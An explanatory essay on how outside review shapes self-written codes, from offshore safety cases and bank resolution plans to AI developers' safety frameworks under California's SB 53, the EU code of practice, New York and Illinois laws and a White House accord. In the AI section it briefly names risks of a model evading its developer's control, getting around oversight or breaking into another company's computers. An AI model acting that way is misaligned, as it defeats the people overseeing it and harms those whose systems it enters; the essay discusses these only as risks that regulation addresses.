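Penalties might discourage the honesty that a self-written code needs. Staff who expect punishment may stop recording near misses, and lawyers may advise against internal audits that could produce evidence for a prosecutor. Punishment can also weaken people's sense of obligation. In an experiment at Israeli day-care centres, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw the fine as a price. Firms may respond differently, though, and McEntaggart and colleagues note that only 4% of the interventions in an international review of behavioural policy targeted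 firms.

A 2008 study of the Audit Policy, by the two researchers who later examined whether firms kept their promises, provides direct evidence from firms. Facilities were more likely to report their own violations if a regulator had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if the law gave them immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Enforcement was therefore associated with more disclosure, provided that firms that came forward were treated better than those that were caught.

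On the earlier figures, a firm that has found its own breach and keeps quiet faces an expected loss of £100,000 if the chance of detection is 5%, or £300,000 if it is 15%. It loses less by disclosing if the reduced penalty and the embarrassment together amount to less than that. More surveillance therefore makes disclosure worthwhile in more cases, while a higher penalty for disclosed breaches makes it worthwhile in fewer. This calculation applies only to firms that already know about a breach. Others may prefer not to look for one, as in Coglianese and Lazer's model of planning.

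American aviation combines inspection with protection for people who report problems. Since 1976, pilots and others have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. The aviation regulator generally does not use these reports for enforcement, but it still inspects airlines and punishes violations it finds in other ways.

Advocates of greater secrecy often cite the nuclear industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute that recorded each member's safety performance and discussed it with the others in private. Joseph Rees concluded in a detailed study that praise and shame among peers had improved safety. But a federal regulator with legal powers backed the institute, and one operator's accident could damage them all. Rees and others doubted that secrecy was essential, and gave more credit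 to the institute's organisation and its leaders, who were former navy officers. McEntaggart and colleagues found no well-documented case in which a "safe space" for sharing information had delivered substantial results. Concern about candour is therefore a good reason to protect honest disclosures, but not to inspect less.

### Conditions that the evidence supports

Official guidance sometimes lists many success factors without showing how strong the evidence is for each. The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015) lists 17, including strong leadership, clear objectives and public awareness. It drew on 23 case studies, most of which had not been independently evaluated, and left out areas where self-regulation had failed. Many failed schemes may also have had clear objectives, so such a list cannot show which factors made the difference.

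The table gives a shorter list, ordered roughly by the strength of the evidence.

| Condition | Main evidence | Strength of support |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation does not choose or pay its reviewer, and someone rechecks the reviewer's work | The randomised experiment by Duflo and colleagues | Strong for honest reporting and moderate for better behaviour, but from one Indian state and not about self-written codes |
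| A regulator regularly examines conduct | Short and Toffel on self-policing promises, and the weak effect of extra random inspections in Gujarat | Moderate, and probably dependent on choosing the right targets |
| Bad findings have consequences | The large response of Gujarat's dirtiest plants, and regulators' use of American toxic release data | Moderate |
| Following the code serves the organisation's own interests | Planning laws, accident prevention under Responsible Care, and British eggs | Moderate, but each case has other possible explanations |
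| A credible threat of stricter rules exists | The RSPB's survey, and the failure of the pub companies' codes | Moderate for getting codes written, weak for getting firms to follow them |
| Promises are specific enough to check | Consumer law, the Hewlett-Packard and Nike cases, and weak explanations under "comply or explain" | Good legal reasons, but little direct evidence of an effect on behaviour |
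| The organisation must publicly explain departures | Studies of British and European listed companies | Weak unless someone challenges poor explanations |

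## Does approval by the outside body make a code work better?

An outside body that must approve a plan can stop a risky activity from starting under a bad one. It is much harder to tell whether approval also makes organisations behave better afterwards, because regulators that approve plans usually also inspect and punish. The table compares four schemes that give the reviewer different powers. It describes the Australian scheme as it stood in 2008.

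| Scheme | Who writes the document | What the reviewer decides | What follows a bad finding | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British offshore safety cases | The installation's operator or owner | Whether to accept the case | The installation cannot start, or has to stop | No disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since, but no comparison group |
| British onshore safety reports | The site's operator | What to conclude about the report, without having to accept it | Demands for improvement, and a compulsory halt if safety measures are seriously deficient | A fairly constant number of serious incidents up to 2013 |
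| Large US banks' resolution plans | The bank | Whether the plan is deficient | The bank must revise the plan, then faces tighter financial rules, limits on growth and finally forced sales | Banks corrected deficient plans, and their funding costs rose |
| Australian telecommunications codes | An industry body | Whether to register the code | The regulator can refuse registration or write a binding standard | Threats produced codes, but a consumer group judged the protection inadequate |

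### Offshore platforms and chemical sites

In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that operators write a safety case for each installation and submit it to the regulator for acceptance. A safety case is an argument that the operator has identified the installation's major hazards and can control them.

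Under the current rules, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, the operator of a production platform must normally submit its safety case at least six months before starting up, and may not start until the regulator has accepted it. For oil and gas, the regulator is the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) acting jointly with the Secretary of State. The operator must review the case at least every five years, and material changes to it have no effect until the regulator accepts them.

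Acceptance of an offshore safety case "does not mean that the installation is safe", according to HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, guidance for inspectors on an earlier version of the rules. The operator has to show that its arrangements are adequate, not prove it, and inspectors do not verify its statements before accepting them. Acceptance is therefore mostly a review of the text. Inspectors can still refuse a case, and so keep a platform shut, if required information is missing, if the management system is unlikely to keep the operator within the law, or if a further reduction in risk is reasonably practicable.

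Onshore sites that hold the largest quantities of dangerous substances write a similar document, called a safety report. Under *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (2015), the regulator must examine the report and, within a reasonable time, either tell the operator its conclusions or, if necessary, prohibit the site from operating. HSE's web page *Permissioning and licensing* confusingly lists acceptance of a safety report among the permissions that allow work to start or continue, but it also lists a "letter of conclusion", which is closer to what the regulations require.

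According to HSE's guide for operators, *Understanding COMAH*, inspectors must assess a new site's report before the site begins to operate. An existing site can keep operating while inspectors examine its revised report, which takes them up to four months, or six if the changes are more significant. Inspectors then visit within six to nine months, partly to check whether the report matches what happens on site.

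### Banks and telephone companies

A resolution plan, often called a living will, explains how a bank could go through bankruptcy quickly without causing a wider financial crisis. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires large US banks to write these plans. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) review them but do not approve them. If both agencies find that a plan is not credible, the bank must correct it. If it fails to, they can impose stricter capital requirements or limit its growth. If the problem persists for two more years, they can order the bank to sell parts of its business.

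In April 2016 the agencies jointly found that five of the eight largest banks had deficient plans. By December four had corrected their plans, but Wells Fargo had left two of its three deficiencies unresolved. The agencies barred it from setting up foreign banking subsidiaries and from acquiring non-bank businesses. Its next revision satisfied them in April 2017, and they lifted the restrictions. The restrictions let the agencies put pressure on Wells Fargo without closing the bank, which kept serving customers throughout.

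In the same review, two other banks avoided formal consequences because these applied only if both agencies found a plan not credible. Only the FDIC reached that finding on Goldman Sachs's plan, and only the Federal Reserve did on Morgan Stanley's.

In the Australian scheme, the regulator's approval of a code did little by itself. CHOICE's *Consumer Protection in the Communications Industry* (2008), a critique by a consumer organisation, describes how industry bodies wrote codes and could submit them to the Australian Communications and Media Authority for registration. A company did not have to comply with a registered code unless it broke the code and the regulator directed it to comply. It risked a civil penalty only if it disobeyed that direction.

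The regulator could also ask the industry to write a code, or could impose a binding standard itself. At least twice it threatened to impose a standard, and each time the industry wrote or amended a code. The regulator has since used this power to replace a code's rules with a binding standard covering customers in financial hardship, which took effect in 2024. In 2025 the government introduced legislation to let the regulator enforce registered codes without first issuing a direction.

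### What approval adds

Advocates of approval can point out that it guarantees a minimum standard, but the level depends on what the regulator tests. An offshore operator that has not shown how it will control a major hazard should be refused approval. The Australian telecommunications regulator's criteria were, in CHOICE's view, largely procedural. They included mandatory wording and arrangements for handling complaints, but no specific level of consumer protection, so a code that promised customers very little could pass.

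Australia's financial regulator sets a stricter test. *The Unusual Place of Industry Codes of Conduct in the Regulatory Framework* (Terry, 2022) reports that the regulator expects an approved code to bind its subscribers by contract and to have a system for checking compliance. The regulator also considers that effective codes clarify the law or go beyond it, and provide remedies for breaches.

Approval also gives the regulator leverage while changes are still cheap. Suppose a platform's owner loses £1 million for each day production is delayed, and the regulator wants a fire wall that costs £20 million. If the regulator withholds acceptance for a month, the owner loses £30 million, so it builds the wall. If the platform were already running and the owner faced at most a 20% chance of a £5 million fine, its expected loss would be only £1 million, and the owner would have no financial reason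 to build the wall.

The regulator can recover this leverage if it has the power to shut down a running platform, but it then has to justify stopping production. It can also misuse the leverage, since an owner facing losses of £30 million may agree to a £20 million change that does little for safety.

The prospect of approval can make earlier, non-binding comments more effective. An offshore operator must notify the regulator of a new platform's design, and the regulator must reply with comments or state that it has none. HSE told its inspectors that an operator could consider these comments and take no action, but that its later safety case might then be unacceptable. A buyer that ignores the Irish food regulator's comments on its code faces no later approval decision.

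Approval makes some breaches easy to identify. Operating a platform without an accepted case is an offence, and an inspector can establish it from the regulator's records. By contrast, under *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015*, the regulator must prohibit an onshore site from operating if its safety measures are "seriously deficient". Deciding whether they are takes more judgement, and the regulator must give reasons, which the operator can challenge on appeal.

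The law can make a plan binding without approval. An offshore operator must follow the procedures in its accepted safety case, unless doing so would endanger people and it had no time to revise the case. The same regulations also require companies to drill according to the plans they have sent to the regulator, although the regulator does not have to accept them. Approval is useful for stopping an activity before it starts, but the law can punish a company for breaking its own plan even if no one approved it.

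### Delay and capture

Delay is the most obvious drawback of approval. When Britain's offshore safety case scheme began, the regulator had to assess a case for every existing installation. *NEW SAFETY RULES CHALLENGE U.K. OPERATORS, REGULATORS*, an article in the Oil & Gas Journal, called this "a huge undertaking". Installations could keep running without an accepted case until the end of November 1995, which avoided a mass shutdown but left many operating under cases the regulator had not yet accepted.

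HSE also agreed with the industry on 61 cases to read first, including at least one from each North Sea operator, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. PRESSING CAMPAIGN TO IMPROVE OFFSHORE SAFETY* (1994). Operators could use HSE's feedback on these to improve their other cases. This spread the lessons faster than assessing each company's cases one after another would have.

Under HSE's *Framework Diagram*, its offshore assessment procedure as revised in 2022, the regulator and the operator can still agree to delay a decision if, for example, the operator answers a query late. Operators may therefore be partly responsible for delays.

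*Review of Enforcement in the Chemicals Industry (COMAH)* (2013), by the British government's business department (BIS), records complaints from onshore companies that other approvals, namely planning permission and consent to store hazardous substances, could take a year or longer and limit growth. The review did not attribute delays of that length to safety reports. This fits the argument that approval slows companies down more than assessment does, although planning decisions raise other issues, such as how close people live to a site.

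Capture is a different risk, in which a regulator puts the industry's interests ahead of the public's. Before Piper Alpha, Britain's energy department both promoted oil production and oversaw offshore safety. After Cullen's inquiry, the government moved safety to HSE so that the body judging safety cases would not also be responsible for maintaining oil production.

An American case shows how little approval can mean. In 2009 the offshore regulator, which also collected royalties from oil companies, approved BP's oil spill response plan for the Gulf of Mexico. The plan listed walruses among the wildlife at risk, although none live there. BP was relying on this plan when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded the following year. The mistake suggests that nobody read the plan carefully, but it doesn't prove that the oil industry had captured the regulator, since an overworked official could also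 have missed the walruses.

A regulator is not necessarily captured by the companies that pay it. British chemical sites pay their regulator by the hour to assess their reports and inspect the sites. BIS puts the total for chemical manufacturing and warehousing at about £3.5 million in 2011–12, or £17,500 per company. These companies cannot switch to a more lenient reviewer, as the Gujarat plants could under the old audit system.

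### Plans written to pass and regulators that will not admit mistakes

If a company's main aim is to get its plan accepted, it may write for the assessor rather than the people who run the plant. Some British chemical companies had a similar worry about safety reports. One of the main themes in BIS's review was that the industry wanted to make sure reports "don't become an end in themselves". These onshore reports do not need formal acceptance, so the problem seems to come from detailed document review in general, not just from approval.

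Australian legislation gave examples of subjects that telephone companies' codes might cover. CHOICE found that the industry gave these examples so much weight that a consumer problem missing from the list was unlikely to appear in a code. An assessor who compares a code only with the list will also miss problems that are not on it.

British onshore inspectors have tried to avoid this by spending less time on documents and more on site. In its guide for operators, HSE calls inspection the most effective way to find out how well a site controls its major risks. The offshore rules also require the operator to run a scheme in which independent specialists examine safety-critical equipment. Inspection and independent examination can both show whether an impressive document describes the real plant, and neither depends on approval.

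Another objection is that a regulator will be slow to condemn a plan it has approved. The offshore regulations give it ample power to do so. It can direct an operator to revise an accepted safety case, provided it explains why. If it doesn't accept the revisions, it can suspend the case, and the operator must then stop operating. It can also prohibit operation if it thinks the measures in a safety case are insufficient. Changing its mind would still be embarrassing, however, so a better test of the objection would be how often the regulator uses these powers against cases it has accepted.

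In 2024 the American bank agencies identified shortcomings, which are less serious than deficiencies, in how JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs planned to wind down their derivatives, contracts whose value depends on other assets. They had found no shortcomings in either bank's plan in 2019 or 2022. It may have been easier for the agencies to criticize plans they had never approved, but they may also have asked harder questions in 2024.

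### Has anyone measured the effect of approval alone?

The evidence on these four schemes does not separate the effect of approval from the effects of inspection and sanctions. Offshore, operators began writing safety cases at about the time a new regulator took over and the rules on fire and emergencies changed. Disasters are also too rare to show whether approval helped. If safety had not improved and a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha happened every 25 years on average, there would be about a 30% chance of none in the 30 years after 1995.

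Onshore, BIS reported about 100 serious incidents a year across roughly 950 sites, some of which do not have to write safety reports. About five a year were major accidents that Britain had to report to the European Union. The regulator told the review that these figures had been fairly constant for some time. They show no recent improvement, but again there is no comparison group.

The best statistical evidence comes from the banks, but it concerns investors' expectations. Nicola Cetorelli and James Traina estimated in 2018 that the living will rules raised the affected banks' yearly cost of capital by 0.22 percentage points. They interpreted this as a smaller hidden subsidy, because investors charge a bank more if they think the government is less likely to rescue it. The scheme does not involve approval, and the estimate covers the combined effect of writing plans, reviewing them and threatening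 sanctions. None of the eight largest banks has failed since the rules began, so nobody knows whether their plans would work.

The two British safety schemes use similar documents, and HSE helps to run both, but they cover different hazards. A platform crew cannot easily leave during a fire, while a chemical site may have thousands of neighbours. If one scheme had fewer accidents, researchers would struggle to tell whether acceptance or the nature of the hazard explained it.

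A fair test would give similar organisations the same inspections and penalties but require only some of them, chosen at random, to get their codes approved. The staggered assessment of the first offshore safety cases was not a fair test because HSE and the industry chose the 61 priority cases together. Operators could also apply the feedback to installations whose cases had not yet been assessed, which would have made the two groups more alike.

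Approval is not always necessary for a code to work. *Identifying appropriate regulatory solutions* (2008), by Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, cites the mobile operators' own code on restricting young people's access to unsuitable content. Ofcom reviewed the scheme in 2008 and judged it effective, although it said such schemes had no formal oversight or explicit legal backstop. It attributed the success to a clear approach, coverage of all the relevant suppliers, and an overlap between what the industry and the public wanted. Ofcom thinks a regulator may need backstop powers where that overlap is missing.

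### The power to object

Some reviewers have a role between approving a plan and only commenting on it. The plan does not need their approval, but they can object, demand changes or halt the activity. The onshore safety reports and the bank plans both work broadly in this way. The offshore regulations are the clearest example. A company usually has to notify the regulator of its plans at least 21 days before it starts drilling a well, and may go ahead unless the regulator objects. The same procedure applies when two installations want to work together in a way that could affect safety.

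The main difference between the schemes is that if the regulator does nothing, an activity waits under an approval scheme but goes ahead under an objection scheme. Suppose 100 companies submit plans, 10 of which are dangerous, and the regulator has time to read only 40 before the planned start dates. If the dangerous plans are spread evenly, it finds four of them. The other 60 companies, 54 with sound plans and six with dangerous ones, wait under an approval scheme but start under an objection scheme.

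On these figures, approval is better if one dangerous start does more harm than nine needless delays. That is plausible for a new oil platform, where a mistake can kill everyone on board, but less so for a routine change to an existing site, especially if an inspector will visit soon. Under either scheme, the regulator can improve the result by reading the riskiest plans first.

Under an objection scheme, the regulator has no approval to defend later, but it must act to stop anything. How easily it can act depends on the test it must meet. Onshore, the regulator has a duty to halt a site only if it finds serious deficiencies, although it can take into account a company's failure to make earlier improvements. A company must not start drilling if the regulator has objected to its plan. In the American scheme, one unconvinced agency can prevent a formal finding against a bank.

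## What must AI developers' safety frameworks contain, and who may check them?

AI developers write their own safety frameworks, and no American or European official has to approve one before the developer releases a model. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, and other governments have added outside checks. The frameworks have different names (Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework) but much the same parts.

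### The parts of a framework

A developer's safety framework lists risk categories, which might include biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control (a model acting outside its developer's control). For each category, the framework sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. For biological weapons, a model might reach the threshold if it could help someone with an ordinary science degree produce a known pathogen. The framework also names the tests that will show whether a model has reached the threshold, such as a trial in which novices plan laboratory work with and without the model's help.

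If the model reaches the threshold, the developer must put certain safeguards in place before release. It might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor what users ask, and guard the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. The framework also names who decides on release. In this example, the chief executive decides after written advice from the head of safety, who can appeal to the board. The last part covers amendments. Here, only the board can change the framework, and the company must publish its reasons.

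A meat processor's hazard plan similarly lists hazards, limits, checks and responses. But a processor can measure an oven's temperature, while an AI developer has to infer a dangerous ability from tests. Suppose 5 of 50 novices produce a workable plan without the model and 7 of 50 with it. That is a 40% increase, but chance could easily explain it. Whether the model has reached the threshold depends on how big a difference the framework requires and how the developer must handle unclear results. If the framework specifies neither, the chief executive can decide after seeing the results, with a launch date approaching.

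### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only large developers need a framework, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), they must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how they approach:

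- incorporating national and international standards and the industry's best practices
- setting capability thresholds and assessing models against them
- applying safeguards based on those assessments
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights
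- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes
- managing risks from the company's own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight.

SB 53 requires developers to describe their approach to each subject, but it doesn't set a threshold, prescribe a test or specify which safeguards are good enough. A developer that rarely uses outside evaluators could arguably satisfy the item on third parties by saying so. American meat inspectors can find a plant in violation because its hazard plan is inadequate, but SB 53 gives California no comparable standard for deciding that a framework covers every subject but is too weak.

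The framework only has to address catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition therefore excludes a model that gave thousands of people harmful medical advice, and it seems to exclude a cyberattack that a human directed closely with a model's help.

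A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Act does not forbid changes that weaken the framework, and it sets no standard for the justification. A developer could drop a safety test on 1 March, release a model the next day and publish the change on 31 March. Hiding the change completely would be hard, because by the time of release the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of the other steps it took under the framework. The Act is unclear on whether the old version still binds the developer until the new one is published.

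Developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers must not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a large developer announces that it ran every test in its framework, but one team had skipped a test. The developer probably has a defence if it had checked with each team and someone lied, but it will struggle to show that the statement was reasonable if it never asked.

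### A strict duty to keep a promise of any strength

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, and does not limit that duty to what is reasonably practicable. English universities, by contrast, have to take only reasonably practicable steps to make sure people follow their free speech codes. The SB 53 duty looks stricter than most of the duties on other industries, but the developer writes the framework and can include the same limit in it.

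For example, a framework might say that the company "will complete an external review before every release". If the company releases a model before the review is complete, it has broken the framework, and an outsider can prove this from the dates of the release and the review. If the framework instead promises "such external review as the company considers appropriate", almost nothing the company does could be a breach. SB 53 does not limit the excuses that a developer can write into its framework, whereas the Office for Students limits the reasons that a university can use to excuse itself.

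Other requirements in the Act are also qualified. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They must do this every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that they specify. They may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

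### Who can enforce SB 53?

The Office of Emergency Services reviews reports of serious incidents, but the Act does not assign it to read or approve frameworks. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. The penalty section, as copied in the legislation tracker GovBuddy's *SB 53*, applies to a large developer that fails to publish a compliant framework, breaks its framework, makes a banned statement or fails to report an incident. A court could therefore review a framework's text or the developer's conduct, but only after the attorney general has found enough evidence to sue.

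The Act does not provide for regular inspections to find that evidence. Earlier proposals would have required third-party audits, according to the law firm Steptoe, but the legislature dropped that requirement. The attorney general can compare a framework with the developer's published reports, but may need an insider to reveal that those reports are wrong.

The Act therefore protects employees whose work includes dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. If such an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Large developers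 must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and pass the reports to their directors at least once a quarter.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, so the theft of model weights counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result, and a model's break-in to another company's computers may not count if nobody is hurt.

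The penalty for each violation depends on its severity, up to a maximum of $1 million. That maximum is 0.2% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold for the duty, and 0.005% for one with revenue of $20 billion. Suppose keeping a promise in its framework would delay the larger developer's release by a week and cost it $20 million. Even if it were certain to be caught and pay the maximum for a single violation, breaking the promise would save it $19 million. Damage to its reputation could outweigh that saving, and so could the penalty if a court counted many violations. The Act does not say how to count them. If each of 30 days without a promised safeguard were a separate violation, the maximum would be $30 million.

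### How other schemes compare

The table compares SB 53 with later American schemes and the European Union's code of practice. SB 813 and AB 1405 are California laws about auditors, so they don't require anyone to write a framework.

| Scheme | Who writes the document | Who sees it | Who audits | Does anyone approve it? | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Large developers | The public, with redactions | No audit required | No | Up to $1m per violation |
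| Safety chapter of the EU code | Developers that sign the code | The Commission's AI Office in full, the public at most in summary | Independent evaluators test models, with exceptions | No, but the Commission can demand changes | For breaching the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| RAISE Act, New York, from January 2027 | Large developers | The public | No audit required | No | Up to $1m, then $3m for later violations |
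| SB 315, Illinois, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Large developers | The public, which also gets a redacted audit report | An independent auditor, every year | No | Up to $1m, then $3m for later violations |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California | No document required | Not applicable | Auditors vetted or registered by the state, if a developer hires one | The state vets auditors, not frameworks | No penalty for doing without an audit |
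| White House accord | Each signatory sets up its own controls | A committee of the company's board receives reports on them | An outside auditor or evaluator | No | No legal penalty |

### The European code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. Developers can show they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A developer that does not sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

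The safety chapter requires each signatory to write a framework. The chapter specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation, which SB 53 does not mention. Signatories must define in advance how much risk is acceptable, with a safety margin, and must not go ahead with a model whose risk is higher. This goes further than California's requirement that developers describe an approach, although the developer still sets the limit.

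The code also lets the regulator see more than the public does. Signatories must give the AI Office, part of the Commission, their unredacted framework within five business days of adopting it. They must also give it a risk report on each model, normally by the time the model is released. They need to publish only summaries, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk. In California, the public can read the redacted framework, but nobody in government routinely receives the full one.

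The framework does not need the AI Office's approval to take effect, but the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. British regulators have a similar power to object to companies' plans for drilling offshore wells. Developers still have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the rules.

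The Commission could fine a developer with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million, but it would have to show that the developer broke the Act intentionally or negligently. It can take a developer's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, but breaking the code is not itself an offence.

The code often uses qualifiers, such as "appropriate" safety measures and an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. These words are less of a loophole than they would be in a Californian framework, because the AI Act itself requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission can argue that a safeguard was inadequate even if the developer's framework described it as appropriate. California's attorney general cannot make that argument against a developer that follows a weak framework.

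Signatories must also get independent evaluators to test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. These evaluators test what the model can do, not whether the company has kept its promises, so their work cannot replace a review of the company's conduct.

### New York's regulator and the Illinois audit

Governor Kathy Hochul approved New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The two laws now require identical frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, so a developer can probably use one document for both states.

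The main difference is who oversees the law. New York is creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the Act, and the office can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert. Staff who read every framework would notice changes that a busy attorney general might miss. Davis Polk describes enforcement as divided between the office and the state's attorney general. Penalties start at $1 million per violation and rise to $3 million for later ones, according to *What the RAISE Act Does*, a guide from the news site AlgeriaTech.

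Illinois also requires developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that the state's House of Representatives passed the bill by 110 votes to none. The Illinois General Assembly defined a frontier AI framework in the same words as California, so the audit is the law's main addition. The Act takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an audit start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

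The Illinois audit covers the developer's conduct. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has appointed senior people to carry out the framework and given them enough power. The Act does not define "internal controls", so auditors will have some freedom to decide how deeply to look. One auditor might only confirm that the developer has a head of safety, while another might read the minutes of the last five release decisions to see whether anyone took that person's advice.

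In Illinois, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, according to a fact sheet by Carahsoft, a technology supplier. This rule presumably stops the auditor from owning shares in the developer, but the developer still chooses and hires the auditor, as plants did in Gujarat before the experiment there. An auditor who wants to be hired again next year therefore has a reason to be lenient.

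The published results will also be incomplete. DLA Piper notes that the developer decides at its own discretion which redactions are necessary, on much the same grounds as in California. The developer then sends the redacted report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy. Enforcement officials therefore start with the same redacted report as the public. The fact sheet lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can enforce them, and the Act gives private citizens no right to sue.

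### Vetting the auditors instead of the frameworks

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a state register of them, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. SB 813 requires a state agency to decide, by January 2028, how auditors can qualify for official designation as "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider auditors' technical expertise and conflicts of interest, and set up procedures for removing the designation from those that misrepresent facts or lose their independence.

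Hiring one of these auditors is voluntary, and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored SB 813, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework". Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, an audit is not a condition of developing or deploying an AI system in California, and it is not a state endorsement of any system. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that it was audited under an identified standard is relevant but not conclusive. A developer can therefore use an audit in its defence, much as an Irish food buyer can cite its own code, but does not get a safe harbour.

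Under SB 813, a company may pay its auditor at "reasonable market rates", but the payment cannot depend on the audit's result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report but does not stop the company from switching to a more lenient auditor the following year.

SB 813 also uses the phrase "to the extent practicable", but applies it to the agency's duties, not a developer's. The agency must, to that extent, follow existing auditing standards and avoid making companies pay for the same check twice, so a report written for Illinois might also serve in California. California's deadline for its criteria is the day the Illinois audit duty begins, so the first Illinois auditors may start work before California has designated anyone.

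### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or founders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed a voluntary agreement called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and to stop them from hacking into other systems. It also agreed to have an internal team check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator check them again, and an independent committee of its board oversee the process.

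Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the government will not appoint a common auditor and that the accord does not specify a testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Outside auditors will thus check whether controls do what the companies have decided they should do. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the accord acknowledges its measures could later become law. That makes it somewhat like the voluntary codes that industries adopt in the hope of avoiding regulation.

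The accord sets no penalty for companies that ignore it, and state law does not punish a signatory merely for failing to keep its promise. But a developer subject to SB 53 could break California's ban on misleading statements if it falsely claimed that an outside auditor had checked its controls on biological risks.

Federal officials can also examine some models directly. In an executive order on AI and cybersecurity signed in June 2026, Trump asked developers to give a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). With this access, officials could find that a model is more dangerous than its developer claims, but they could not tell whether the developer has followed its framework.

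### What Congress might change

A federal law could replace the state rules. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would require large developers to publish frameworks and hire licensed independent auditors every six months. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the auditors would have full access to a company's records, staff and systems. The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation per day, whereas SB 53 leaves open how to count violations. In exchange, for three years states could not regulate how companies build AI models. The audit and transparency duties would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

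According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the two representatives then split the draft into 11 bills. One bill, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would require plans for managing severe risks and review by independent verification organizations. Trahan's office said the wider package would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

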